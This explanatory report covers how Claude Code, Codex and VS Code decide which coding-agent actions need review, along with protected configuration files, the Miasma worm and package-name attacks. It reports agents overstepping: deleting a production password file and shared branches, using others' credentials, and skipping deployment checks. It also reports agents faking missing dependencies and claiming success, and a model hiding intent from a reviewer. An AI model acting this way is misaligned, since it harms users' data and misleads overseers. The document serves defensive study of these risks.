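# Deciding which actions of a coding agent need review, by what they touch

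## Why agent actions are sorted before anyone reviews them

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, editing files and running commands until it has finished the programming task a user gave it. Most of its actions are harmless, but a few could wipe out a company's data, and they come faster than anyone can read them. So the companies that build and use coding agents write policies that set in advance which kinds of action may run freely, which must wait for review and which are forbidden.

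The model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns some of that text into actions on the computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, which names one action for the harness to carry out, such as printing the contents of a file. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model answers with a message. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

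A tool call has no effect until the harness executes it, so the harness can first choose to run it, refuse it or escalate it. Escalating a call means holding it until a person or a separate reviewing model has decided. Anthropic documents that in Claude Code the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but don't change those rules.

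### One bug fix, from prompt to merge

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a typical small task, fixing a bug in a program's login code. The agent might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, test again, correct a style error and test once more before it records the result.

Reading changes nothing, and both Claude Code and Codex normally let an agent read the project's files without asking. Edits are the first actions that someone might want to hold for review. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes two ways Claude Code handles edits. In Manual mode, the harness asks the user before most edits. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user, but most edits inside the project folder skip this review. The reasoning is that programmers keep their projects under version control, usually with a tool called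 Git, which stores earlier versions of every file and shows what has changed since.

A coding agent runs tests with a shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes, but shell commands can do far more than run tests. Codex therefore runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on which files and network addresses a command can reach. A command that stays within these limits runs without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the harness holds an action that would exceed them, such as editing a file outside the permitted folders or contacting a blocked network address.

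Suppose the fix needs a package, which is code that someone else has published for reuse. The agent would download it from a registry, a public or private server such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). The manifest lists the packages the project uses, and the lockfile records the exact version of each. By default, Claude Code's auto mode allows the agent to install packages that one of these files already lists, but this exemption does not cover a package the agent has just picked.

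Once the tests pass, the agent commits the change, which saves it to the project's history on the user's machine. It then pushes the commit to the shared copy of the project, usually on a branch (a separate line of work), and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. A push often starts the build pipeline, an automated sequence that assembles the software, tests it and sometimes releases it. Auto mode allows an ordinary push, but it blocks a force push, which overwrites the shared history, and it blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. After the merge, the pipeline may deploy the new version to the servers that customers use. Some teams also keep infrastructure as code, text files that a tool uses to create or destroy servers, networks and access rights, so merging an edit to these files can delete a server.

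Reviewing at the pull request is the simplest option and lets a colleague read the whole change at leisure, but it comes too late for many actions other than file edits. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, a page in the manual for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, points out that restoring the files does not reverse a completed command, network request or deployment. If an action would affect anything outside the project's files, a reviewer can prevent those effects only by stopping it before it runs.

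### Undoing, reach and authorisation

Published policies differ in wording, but three criteria recur: whether an action can be undone, whose property it affects, and whether the user authorised it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a grading exercise that uses all three. Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model score each on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale measured harm, combining reversibility and reach. Overwriting a scratch file, which is reversible and stays in the user's own workspace, scored 0; deleting rows from a production database, the live one that customers depend on, scored 7; and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It makes sense to score this separately, because deleting old rows is ordinary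 maintenance when the database's owner orders it, but a reviewer needs to catch the same deletion when the agent does it on its own initiative.

None of the three can be judged from the command alone. Deleting a scratch file the agent made ten minutes ago harms nobody, but deleting a branch from the shared server may destroy a colleague's unfinished work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which even the command is the same. The user asks the agent to tidy a folder with five files: two pieces of junk, two project documents, and .env.old, which holds the only copy of the production passwords. The agent is supposed to delete the junk, but three of the four agents tested also deleted .env.old with the same command. Because the junk was gone too, a test of whether the task succeeded would have passed them.

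Harnesses have begun to look up facts about the target for this reason. Before Claude Code runs a Git command that would discard uncommitted work, it checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. Before a push, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. If a sweeping delete specifies its target only through a variable whose value the classifier does not have, auto mode blocks the command until the agent writes out the path.

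An action's blast radius is how much damage it can do if it goes wrong, and to whose property. By default, auto mode's classifier trusts only the working folder and the shared repositories already attached to it, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. An organisation has to list anything else it wants treated as its own. On a shared computing cluster, the agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but it may not use a filter that also matches other people's jobs.

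Authorisation is the hardest of the three to judge, because users say so little. Anthropic's guide holds that "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, while "force-push this branch" does. Permission for force-pushing in general, with no branch named, clears nothing. Qu and colleagues put the idea into a formula. An operation op is overeager if

$$\text{op} \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{\text{op}} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{\text{op}} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

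Here $A$ is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. The first term in the brackets is true if the operation changes anything, and the second is true if it reads from a place on a fixed list of sensitive locations, such as the folder with the user's login keys. Reading an ordinary file satisfies neither term, even if the prompt didn't authorise it.

Qu and colleagues wrote their scenarios in two versions, identical except for a block of text stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without that block and in none with it. The agent could respect stated boundaries but was much worse at inferring unstated ones, and people asking for a tidy-up rarely say what they consent to.

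### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous and illustrates them with cases adapted from an internal incident log.

Overeagerness has the most examples. The agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent ran into a login error mid-task and began searching configuration files and system settings for other credentials instead of asking the user. When a deployment failed its preliminary check, a third agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Each action looks like ordinary problem-solving,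 and Anthropic remarks that overeagerness is tricky to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning.

Anthropic has reported other incidents like the credential search. In its February 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model, unable to log in to the code-hosting site GitHub, found a misplaced access token and used it, aware that the token belonged to someone else. By August, Anthropic had also reported actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

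In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges the blast radius of its action. It might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In one case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to anyone. Mistakes and overeagerness are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic classifies the case of the deleted branches as overeagerness but also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction.

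The remaining two reasons are prompt injection, where someone hijacks the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page it reads, and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not see the latter in practice. In its later system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings indicates it is aware of transgressing as it does so. The model isn't pursuing its own goal in these cases, but its behavior is more serious than an innocent mistake. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

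Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, whatever produced it. This is a large part of the case for sorting actions by what they touch, because a reviewer who can see that a command would delete a shared branch does not need to know why the agent issued it. The argument is weaker for a model that hides its intentions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, which describes OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) caution that such a model could make a harmful request look benign, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. They do not offer their system as protection against this.

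### Asking too often and not asking at all

Although blocking works whatever the cause, a policy that requires approval too often can end up protecting less than one that seldom requires it. An agent that has to wait for a person every few minutes can't do long tasks, and the person soon stops reading the prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see. On OpenAI's side, Trębacz and colleagues report that some users respond by switching to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Others write standing permissions so broad that any command beginning with "python" runs unreviewed, which covers nearly anything a program can do.

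Without review, only the model's own restraint limits what an agent does. Qu and colleagues measured that restraint by running agents with no permission gate. Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the model. OpenHands, whose harness stops to ask before continuing, stayed between 0.2% and 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness, so the harness seems to matter at least as much as the model. A similar benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless-looking tasks. Both sets of tasks were full of deliberate temptations, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

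Both companies have responded by limiting review to actions that could do real damage. OpenAI (2026) says that when its own staff use Codex, everyday low-risk actions should meet no friction and riskier ones should stop for review. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 were requests to cross its boundary, and under manual approval each would have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent handled them instead and rejected seven.

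## Files that run code or change the agent's permissions

It is reasonable to let an agent make most edits inside the project folder without review, because version control can undo them. Edits to a small class of files still need review, because some program on the developer's machine reads these files and runs the commands in them. Adding a line to one of these files therefore amounts to running a program later, and version control can't undo what that program does.

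Some files contain commands that run later, when someone commits, opens a terminal window or starts a build. This makes review harder, because the harness judges the agent's action when it happens, and at that point it is an ordinary edit. The commands often run outside the agent's sandbox and with all of the user's own access. Other files contain no commands but hold the agent's permission rules, so editing them can change what the harness allows from then on. Claude Code, Codex and VS Code therefore each have protected paths, which are files and folders whose changes the harness escalates or refuses even when it lets ordinary edits through.

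### What sets off each kind of file

A build hook is a command that a tool runs automatically at a set point. Git stores its hooks as scripts in the project's .git folder and runs them, for example, before a commit to check code style, or after a merge. Git doesn't track the contents of this folder, so you can't use Git to undo an agent's edits there. Teams that want to share hooks often keep them in ordinary project files, using a hook manager such as Husky or Lefthook. Git's settings file, .gitconfig, can also name programs for Git to run.

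A shell is the program that executes typed commands. Two widely used shells, Bash and Zsh, run start-up files such as .bashrc and .zshrc from the user's home folder when a terminal window opens. Developers use these files to define shortcuts and to set where the shell looks for programs. Since the files sit outside any one project, a single added line affects all of the developer's work. An .envrc file does a similar job for one folder. Once the user has allowed the file, a tool named direnv runs it when the user enters that folder.

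Build tools and package managers run commands specified in their settings. In a JavaScript project, the manifest, package.json, lists the commands behind names like "test", so editing that entry changes what happens when a developer runs the tests. The package manager pnpm runs the code in .pnpmfile.cjs during installation, in addition to any install scripts in the packages themselves. Other settings determine where code is downloaded from. The file gradle-wrapper.properties gives the web address from which a Java project downloads its build tool, Gradle, and .npmrc can set the registry from which npm downloads packages. Changing either address can bring different code onto the machine. Workflow files list the commands that the build pipeline runs on a server.

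VS Code keeps a project's editor settings in a .vscode folder, and those settings can define a task that starts when someone opens the project. The JetBrains equivalent is the .idea folder. Many teams also configure a development container, an isolated environment in which the editor opens the project. The container's settings can list commands to run during set-up.

The newest kind of file configures the coding agents themselves. Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run a command at the start of each session if the project's settings define one. A tool-server list, often a file named .mcp.json, names programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the harness may start those programs on the user's machine. The project's settings can also contain permission rules. In Claude Code, an allow rule pre-approves matching actions, so an agent that could freely write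 its own allow rules could exempt its own actions from review.

Instruction files contain only text for the model, but an agent may follow the instructions in them. VS Code added automatic loading of one such file, AGENTS.md, in September 2025, according to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025).

Anthropic limits how far a project's own settings can loosen Claude Code's checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a settings file inside the project can't start a session in auto mode or in bypassPermissions mode, which skips almost every check. The user or the organisation has to choose those modes elsewhere. Auto mode's classifier also blocks the agent from writing to its session transcripts, the history files where Claude Code stores notes for its own checks.

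### Miasma and the trust prompt

In June 2026 attackers used Miasma, a worm (malware that spreads itself), to put start-up commands into these files. The Taiwanese news site iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub* traces Miasma to Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared among npm packages in September 2025 and whose source code a hacker group published in May 2026. Miasma first spread through infected packages, beginning with 32 official packages from the software company Red Hat on 1 June. Two days later it also began to spread without infected packages.

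SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes that route. In 49 seconds, the worm pushed the same change to five repositories belonging to one open-source developer, probably with a stolen access token. The change added a malicious program and edited five settings files, each meant to start it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run the program at the start of a session, VS Code when someone opened the folder, and npm when someone ran the tests. For Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the attackers wrote an instruction to run the program as part of setting up the project. The program stole credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, which let the worm reach more repositories.

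SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven kinds of settings file across the whole campaign. Two of them belong to Composer and Bundler, the package managers for PHP and Ruby. The company argues that any settings file that can start a command should count as code, and that almost nobody reviews such files.

SafeDep sells protection against attacks like this one, so its account needs support from elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts the repositories, provides some. Constantin (2026), in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, reported that GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations after the worm had planted malicious code. SafeDep found 123 repositories by searching GitHub for the planted Claude Code and Gemini CLI settings, and it treats that count as a minimum because the search covers only part of GitHub.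 Neither figure measures the number of developers whose machines ran the program. SafeDep offers only a rough proxy for that, the 1,459 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) on the first five repositories.

SafeDep's two articles differ on how easily the program started. One says that it ran as soon as a developer opened an infected project in VS Code or Claude Code, with no further interaction. The other says that in most cases the developer would first see a one-time trust prompt, but that developers click through such prompts without reading them. The second account fits the VS Code manual better. Until the user trusts a folder, the editor opens it in a restricted mode that turns off tasks, debugging and agents.

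After the user trusts a project, the tool servers in its settings can start without a separate prompt. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* therefore advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in restricted mode and check their tasks, hooks and tool-server commands before trusting them. According to GitHub's (2026) summary of VS Code's June releases, users can now browse a new folder before trusting it.

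Miasma's developers, or whoever took over their code, seem to have meant to target more of these files. The threat-intelligence company Dataminr examined what appears to be the worm's source code, which had leaked onto GitHub, and found that it targets 13 coding agents and 15 tools in all. The files Dataminr confirmed from the attack of 5 June belonged to only three agents. In October, *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) reported two more campaigns that exploited stolen developer credentials, and named the configuration of coding assistants among the blind spots they exposed.

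This is good evidence that attackers want to control these files. It is much weaker evidence about what coding agents write, because Miasma didn't need an agent to make its edits. It pushed them with stolen credentials, and a developer then received them with the rest of the project. The trust prompt addresses files that arrive this way, while protected paths address changes the agent itself makes, whether through mistakes, overeagerness or planted instructions.

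### Claude Code's protected paths

Of the three products, Claude Code has the longest published list, with ten folders and 37 file names.

| What the files control | Protected folders | Protected files |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Git and its hooks | .git, .config/git, .husky | .gitconfig, .gitmodules, .pre-commit-config.yaml and four variants of lefthook.yml |
| Shell start-up | none | .bashrc, .zshrc, .profile, .envrc and eight others |
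| Package managers | .yarn | .npmrc, .yarnrc, .pnpmfile.cjs, bunfig.toml and four others |
| Build tools | .cargo, .mvn | .bazelrc, .bazelversion, .bazeliskrc, gradle-wrapper.properties, maven-wrapper.properties |
| Editors and development containers | .vscode, .idea, .devcontainer | .devcontainer.json |
| Search and code checking | none | .ripgreprc, pyrightconfig.json |
| The agent and its tool servers | .claude | .mcp.json, .claude.json |

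The .claude folder has one exception, a subfolder where Claude Code keeps working copies of the project. Anthropic doesn't explain the individual entries. It says the list as a whole prevents accidental damage to the repository's state and Claude's own configuration, which is a more modest aim than stopping an attacker.

What happens to a write depends on the permission mode.

| Permission mode | A write to a protected path |
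| :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| acceptEdits, which lets ordinary edits run | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan, in which the agent proposes changes before making them | The classifier decides if auto mode is available; otherwise Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | The classifier decides |
| dontAsk, which runs only pre-approved actions | Claude Code refuses it |
| bypassPermissions | It runs |

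There are two exceptions. If the user started the session with bypassPermissions available, a protected write also runs in plan mode. If the user started it with the --restricted option, the classifier can't approve a protected write.

In auto mode, a write to a protected file goes to the classifier, which may approve it without a person looking at the change. Most other project edits are exempt from this check. This saves an interruption for someone who wants the agent to update a hook, but the protection is only as good as the classifier's judgment.

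Users can't approve these writes in advance with an allow rule. Claude Code checks for protected paths before it evaluates the allow rules in settings files, so a rule that permits every edit inside .claude doesn't change the outcomes in the table. The order matters most for that folder because some allow rules are stored there, and an agent with standing permission to edit it could add more. When Claude Code prompts the user about a write inside .claude, the user can still choose to allow further changes there until the session ends. Deny rules block matching actions in every mode, including bypassPermissions.

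The check also covers some shell commands. In acceptEdits mode, the agent can run common file commands such as mv, cp and sed inside the project folder without approval, but Claude Code still requires approval if one of them would write to a protected path. Most other shell commands need approval in that mode anyway.

### Codex's read-only folders

Codex protects far fewer paths and relies on the operating system to enforce the protection. In the default sandbox, the agent can write to the project folder, but the .git, .agents and .codex folders inside it are read-only, along with everything they contain. The last two hold instructions and settings for agents. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when .git is a file pointing to a folder elsewhere, as happens when a developer has several working copies of one project, Codex protects both the file and that folder.

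Because the operating system enforces the limit, Codex doesn't have to work out from a command's text what it will write. The limit applies both to the agent's own commands and to any script it runs inside the sandbox. It can also block routine work. For example, Git stores each new commit inside .git, so a commit may need permission to run outside the sandbox.

OpenAI says that letting its reviewing agent answer such requests instead of the user doesn't weaken the protected paths. But full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the protection on the read-only folders.

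When a session begins, OpenAI's Codex checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends its usual mode, which has write access to the project. Otherwise it recommends read-only mode. Depending on the set-up, it may also stay in read-only mode until the user says they trust the folder.

### VS Code's approval patterns

VS Code decides which changes need review by matching file names and locations against patterns. Microsoft introduced the check in September 2025, explaining that an agent might accidentally or maliciously change or delete a configuration file, with immediate side effects on the user's machine. The default patterns initially covered common system folders, files outside the project, and dotfiles (files whose names begin with a dot, which mostly hold settings). These defaults cover many of the files on Claude Code's list without naming each one.

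Users can write their own patterns. The example in Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* lets every edit through except those to JSON files in .vscode folders and files named .env. A list like this covers both the JSON files, which can start commands, and .env files, which usually run nothing but often hold passwords and keys.

The data company Snowflake publishes a comparable set of defaults for its agent. The agent has to ask before it edits .env, the JSON files in .vscode, anything in .git, package.json and its lockfile, or various build files. One of these build files is build.rs, a program that the Rust build tool compiles and runs before it builds the project. If several patterns match a file, the last one applies.

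When an agent in VS Code tries to edit a file that needs approval, the editor prompts the user before saving the change. Microsoft distinguishes this prompt from the later review, in which the user keeps or undoes each edit. By then the edits are already on disk, so tests run with the changed files. The later review suits most source code, but if the agent edited a file that starts a command, the command may already have run.

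Several settings remove the approval prompt for some or all actions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a level named Allow all, which runs every tool call without confirmation, and a global setting that does the same in every project. Saving an approval for one file lets later edits to that file through without a prompt. At a level between manual approval and Allow all, a language model evaluates each call, and the user sees only those it doesn't approve. Microsoft warns that this model can make mistakes.

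### Limits that the makers document

The number of files on a protected list is a poor measure of how well they are protected. Codex lists three folders but makes them read-only for every process in its sandbox. VS Code's patterns can cover any file the user specifies, but they apply only to supported editing tools. Microsoft says that requiring approval for sensitive edits does not guarantee that commands and other tools won't change those files. The approval requirement also doesn't stop an agent from reading a file, which matters for files like .env.

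VS Code has separate rules for shell commands. The editor tries to identify which commands a line contains and which files they would change, but it can misread the syntax of some shells and detects only some file writes. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox or a container for risky work. A sandbox can protect shell start-up files from the agent's commands and from any program those commands start. It does not cover the editor's built-in file tools, which rely on the approval patterns, so a user needs both controls to guard against both routes. As of late 2026, Microsoft still labels the sandbox a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

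The settings also don't carry over from one agent to another. VS Code can run sessions with Copilot, Claude or Codex, each with its own harness, and Microsoft tells users not to assume that a setting for one harness protects another. Hooks that users write as safety checks vary in what they cover and in what happens when they fail, so Microsoft also warns against treating them as universal permission checks.

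No such list can be complete, because any new tool may add another settings file that starts a command. Anthropic describes its list as "a small set of paths" and says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Microsoft leaves users to add patterns for their own projects. It also asks them to look at every changed or untracked file before they commit, because VS Code's list of an agent's edits can omit changes made by commands and scripts.

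## Package names: invented, confused and look-alike

When a coding agent adds a package, it writes a name into the manifest or an install command, and the package manager fetches whatever the registry holds under that name. A wrong name can do harm immediately, because installing a Python package can run code from it, as Bagmar and Saraf (2026) note in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They also note that developers used to catch some bad names just before pressing Enter. That chance is lost when an agent is told to "set up this project". Anyone judging whether a package is safe therefore first needs to know whether it is the one the author meant.

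A package name can mislead in three ways, which differ in who or what makes the mistake. With look-alike names, a person usually mistypes the name of a real package or copies someone else's typo. Typosquatting means registering a package under such a name in the hope that people will install it by accident. In dependency confusion, the author gives the right name, but the package manager fetches a public package instead of a private one with the same name. In package hallucination, a language model refers to a package that doesn't exist. Installing it fails at first, but becomes dangerous if someone registers a malicious package under the invented name, which is called slopsquatting.

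Registering a package name takes almost no effort, because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

### Look-alike names

Typosquatting is more than a decade older than coding agents. Bagmar and Saraf cite an early measurement in which a researcher counted 45,334 installations of look-alike packages in two weeks across the package managers for Python, JavaScript and Ruby.

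Some wrong names are harmless but show how common the mistake is. Python programs load the machine-learning package scikit-learn as sklearn, so many people try to install it under that name too. The package called sklearn is an empty placeholder with a message to install scikit-learn instead, and it had almost 1.8 million downloads in 30 days in mid-2026. Typos also persist in Python dependency lists. Bagmar and Saraf found a misspelling of tqdm, a package that displays progress bars, in more than 960 of these lists on GitHub. The count is rough and includes copies of the same project. An agent that installs from any of these lists will repeat the typo.

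Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents notice a bad package name, source or version in a Python project's setup files. They asked each agent to install everything the project needed, without mentioning security. They tried nine combinations of harness and model, and for names alone they used 40 packages with three runs each. The agents corrected obvious misspellings in essentially every run. They did worse on plausible alternative spellings, such as a real name without its hyphen, and more capable models weren't consistently better at catching these.

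The agents were much weaker at checking where a package came from. When the setup files pointed to an untrusted registry, nearly all of them installed from it. The harness also affected the results. The same model caught one untrusted source in 10 of 10 runs with one harness, but in only 9 of 30 with another. The second harness did better in a variant with a different kind of address, so neither was safer in both cases.

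None of the four harnesses looked up package names automatically before installing, so the model or a person reading the command had to judge whether a name was right. The models often had the knowledge to do this. One agent installed a misspelled package without comment, then fully described the checks it had skipped when asked whether it had verified the package.

### Dependency confusion

Many companies keep their own packages on a private registry and take everything else from a public one. If the package manager finds the same name in both, some configurations make it install the package with the higher version number. Willison (2021) singled out an option in pip, Python's package manager, that works this way. A stranger who publishes a package with the same name as a company's internal package and a higher version number may therefore get it installed inside that company, even though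 every developer there wrote the right name.

Security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the problem in February 2021. According to software developer Nesbitt, Birsan found internal package names in files and error messages that companies had accidentally exposed. He then published packages under those names, with code that reported back when someone installed them. The packages reached the internal systems of more than 35 companies. MacRumors (2021) listed Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp, Tesla and Uber among them, and noted that Birsan didn't have to trick any employee. He earned over $130,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws.

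Attackers have since used dependency confusion to steal data. Bagmar and Saraf describe an attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in which a malicious public package took the place of one of the library's own dependencies. The package copied login keys and other settings from the machines of people who had run the standard install command.

Companies had to correct the problem one project or one build at a time. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* attributes the problem to how people had configured their package managers. Makers of package tools responded with guidance and safer defaults. Microsoft published a white paper on what it called the "substitution attack", as TechRadar's *Microsoft sounds the alarm over new 'dependency confusion' attack technique* reported. Microsoft (2021) also added a protection to its own package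 service that teams must relax to accept outside versions of a package. For PHP, Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* covers the same problem.

GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) describes what are now the standard fixes. One is to put internal packages in a reserved scope, a package-name prefix such as @mycompany. On the public npm registry, only the scope's owner can publish under it. GitHub advises companies to register their scope there even if they never publish anything, because a badly configured build will then fail with a "not found" error instead of downloading a stranger's code.

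The other fix is to send every request to a single internal registry, which fetches public packages for the company. In a JavaScript project, a line in .npmrc sets this up. The internal registry has to be strict about names the company uses. GitHub warns against merging public versions into the list for an internal package, and against falling back to the public registry after the company deletes an internal package. This fallback can happen in a common set-up, which SLSA (2024) describes, that checks the private registry first and the public one only when a package is missing.

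A coding agent could undo this protection with one edit to .npmrc, a file that Claude Code protects. An agent can also hide the protection's warning. GitHub tells companies never to ignore a failed build, since a "not found" error may be the only sign that a name is pointing to the wrong place. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that in initial tests, two research agents tried and failed to install an unavailable package they needed, wrote a local imitation that let the tests run without the package's real functions, and reported success. This happened in almost every run, with several different models. The agents' instructions did not forbid replacing a dependency. When a missing component could be found in a public source, one of the agents recovered it correctly in all three projects tried.

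### How often models invent names

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented package hallucination in 2023. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* summarises a later test, in which Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noted which nonexistent packages they recommended repeatedly. One was huggingface-cli, a wrong name for a real tool. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. The figure doesn't show how many people or programs got the name from a model, since a person could easily guess it too. The Python developer Seth Larson suggested the word "slopsquatting" in a conversation with Nesbitt in April 2025.

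Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They gave 16 models two sets of programming requests. One set came from popular questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other from the descriptions of the most downloaded packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

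It is hard to tell which packages a piece of code needs, because an import line, which loads part of a package into a program, may use a different name from the one needed to install it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took names from any install commands in the model's answer, asked the model which packages its code required, and separately asked it which packages the original task would require. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the lists of packages on PyPI or npm in January 2024.

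Of the 2.23 million package names collected in the study, 19.7% didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all three from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. These figures could be too low, because an invented name that someone had already registered would have counted as real. Install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so many of the names must have come from the answers to follow-up questions. The study is therefore better evidence of what models recommend when a developer asks than of what their code would install.

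A package name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each ten times. The same name came back in all ten repeats for 43% of the requests and in none for 39%. Most of the invented names (81%) were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so a tool that looks for typos would miss most of them. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for the wrong language. Almost none were packages that PyPI had deleted.

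Giving models relevant information makes them invent fewer package names, but doesn't stop them entirely. When Spracklen and colleagues added relevant real package names to the prompt, one model's rate of invented names fell from 16.14% to 12.24%. Retraining the model on correct answers cut the rate to 2.66%, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reported a Python rate of 24.7% across eight models, which fell to 11.5% when the models received retrieved information. Some of these models were very small, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented almost half of the packages it named.

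### The 2026 replication

Churilov reran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He collected one answer per prompt, 199,840 in total. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. DeepSeek, the only open model, had a rate of 4.80%, so the large gap between open and proprietary models in 2024 had closed among leading models.

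The best of these models did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. The comparison is imperfect because Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models which packages they needed. The new models may also have seen the prompts in training, because the prompts had been public since January 2025, which would make the models' rates look better than they are.

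Churilov reports two rates for each model:

$$\text{mention-level rate} = \frac{\text{mentions of invented packages}}{\text{all package mentions}}$$

$$\text{generation-level rate} = \frac{\text{answers with at least one invented package}}{\text{all answers}}$$

The mention-level and generation-level rates can rank models differently. Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate, 5.02%, but the lowest generation-level rate, 2.15% (the highest was 3.39%). It declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. Those responses contain no package names, so they don't affect the mention-level rate, but they still count as answers, which lowers the generation-level rate. The mention-level rate is more useful for someone who reviews individual installations, because it comes closer to the chance that any one name is wrong.

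| Model | Invented, as a share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

These figures come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, published in November 2026, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The biggest error in the earlier versions was counting a correct import as an invented package whenever the package had a different name on the registry. Those versions also relied on package lists from before the experiment, so packages published in the meantime looked invented, and they included names that no registry would accept. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the number of mentions of invented packages from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed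 were correct import names.

For the new version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries in two ways and repeated both checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if every check failed to find it. Churilov also compared publication dates with the date of each answer, so a package published after the answer still counted as invented.

Of the invented names, 104 came from all five models. These are especially useful to an attacker, because one malicious package could reach users of any of the five. An attacker can't register all of them, because four belong to a scope that an organisation already owns and PyPI blocks some names. Churilov doesn't have a current count of how many an outsider could register. Just over half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, so invented names and look-alike names partly overlap.

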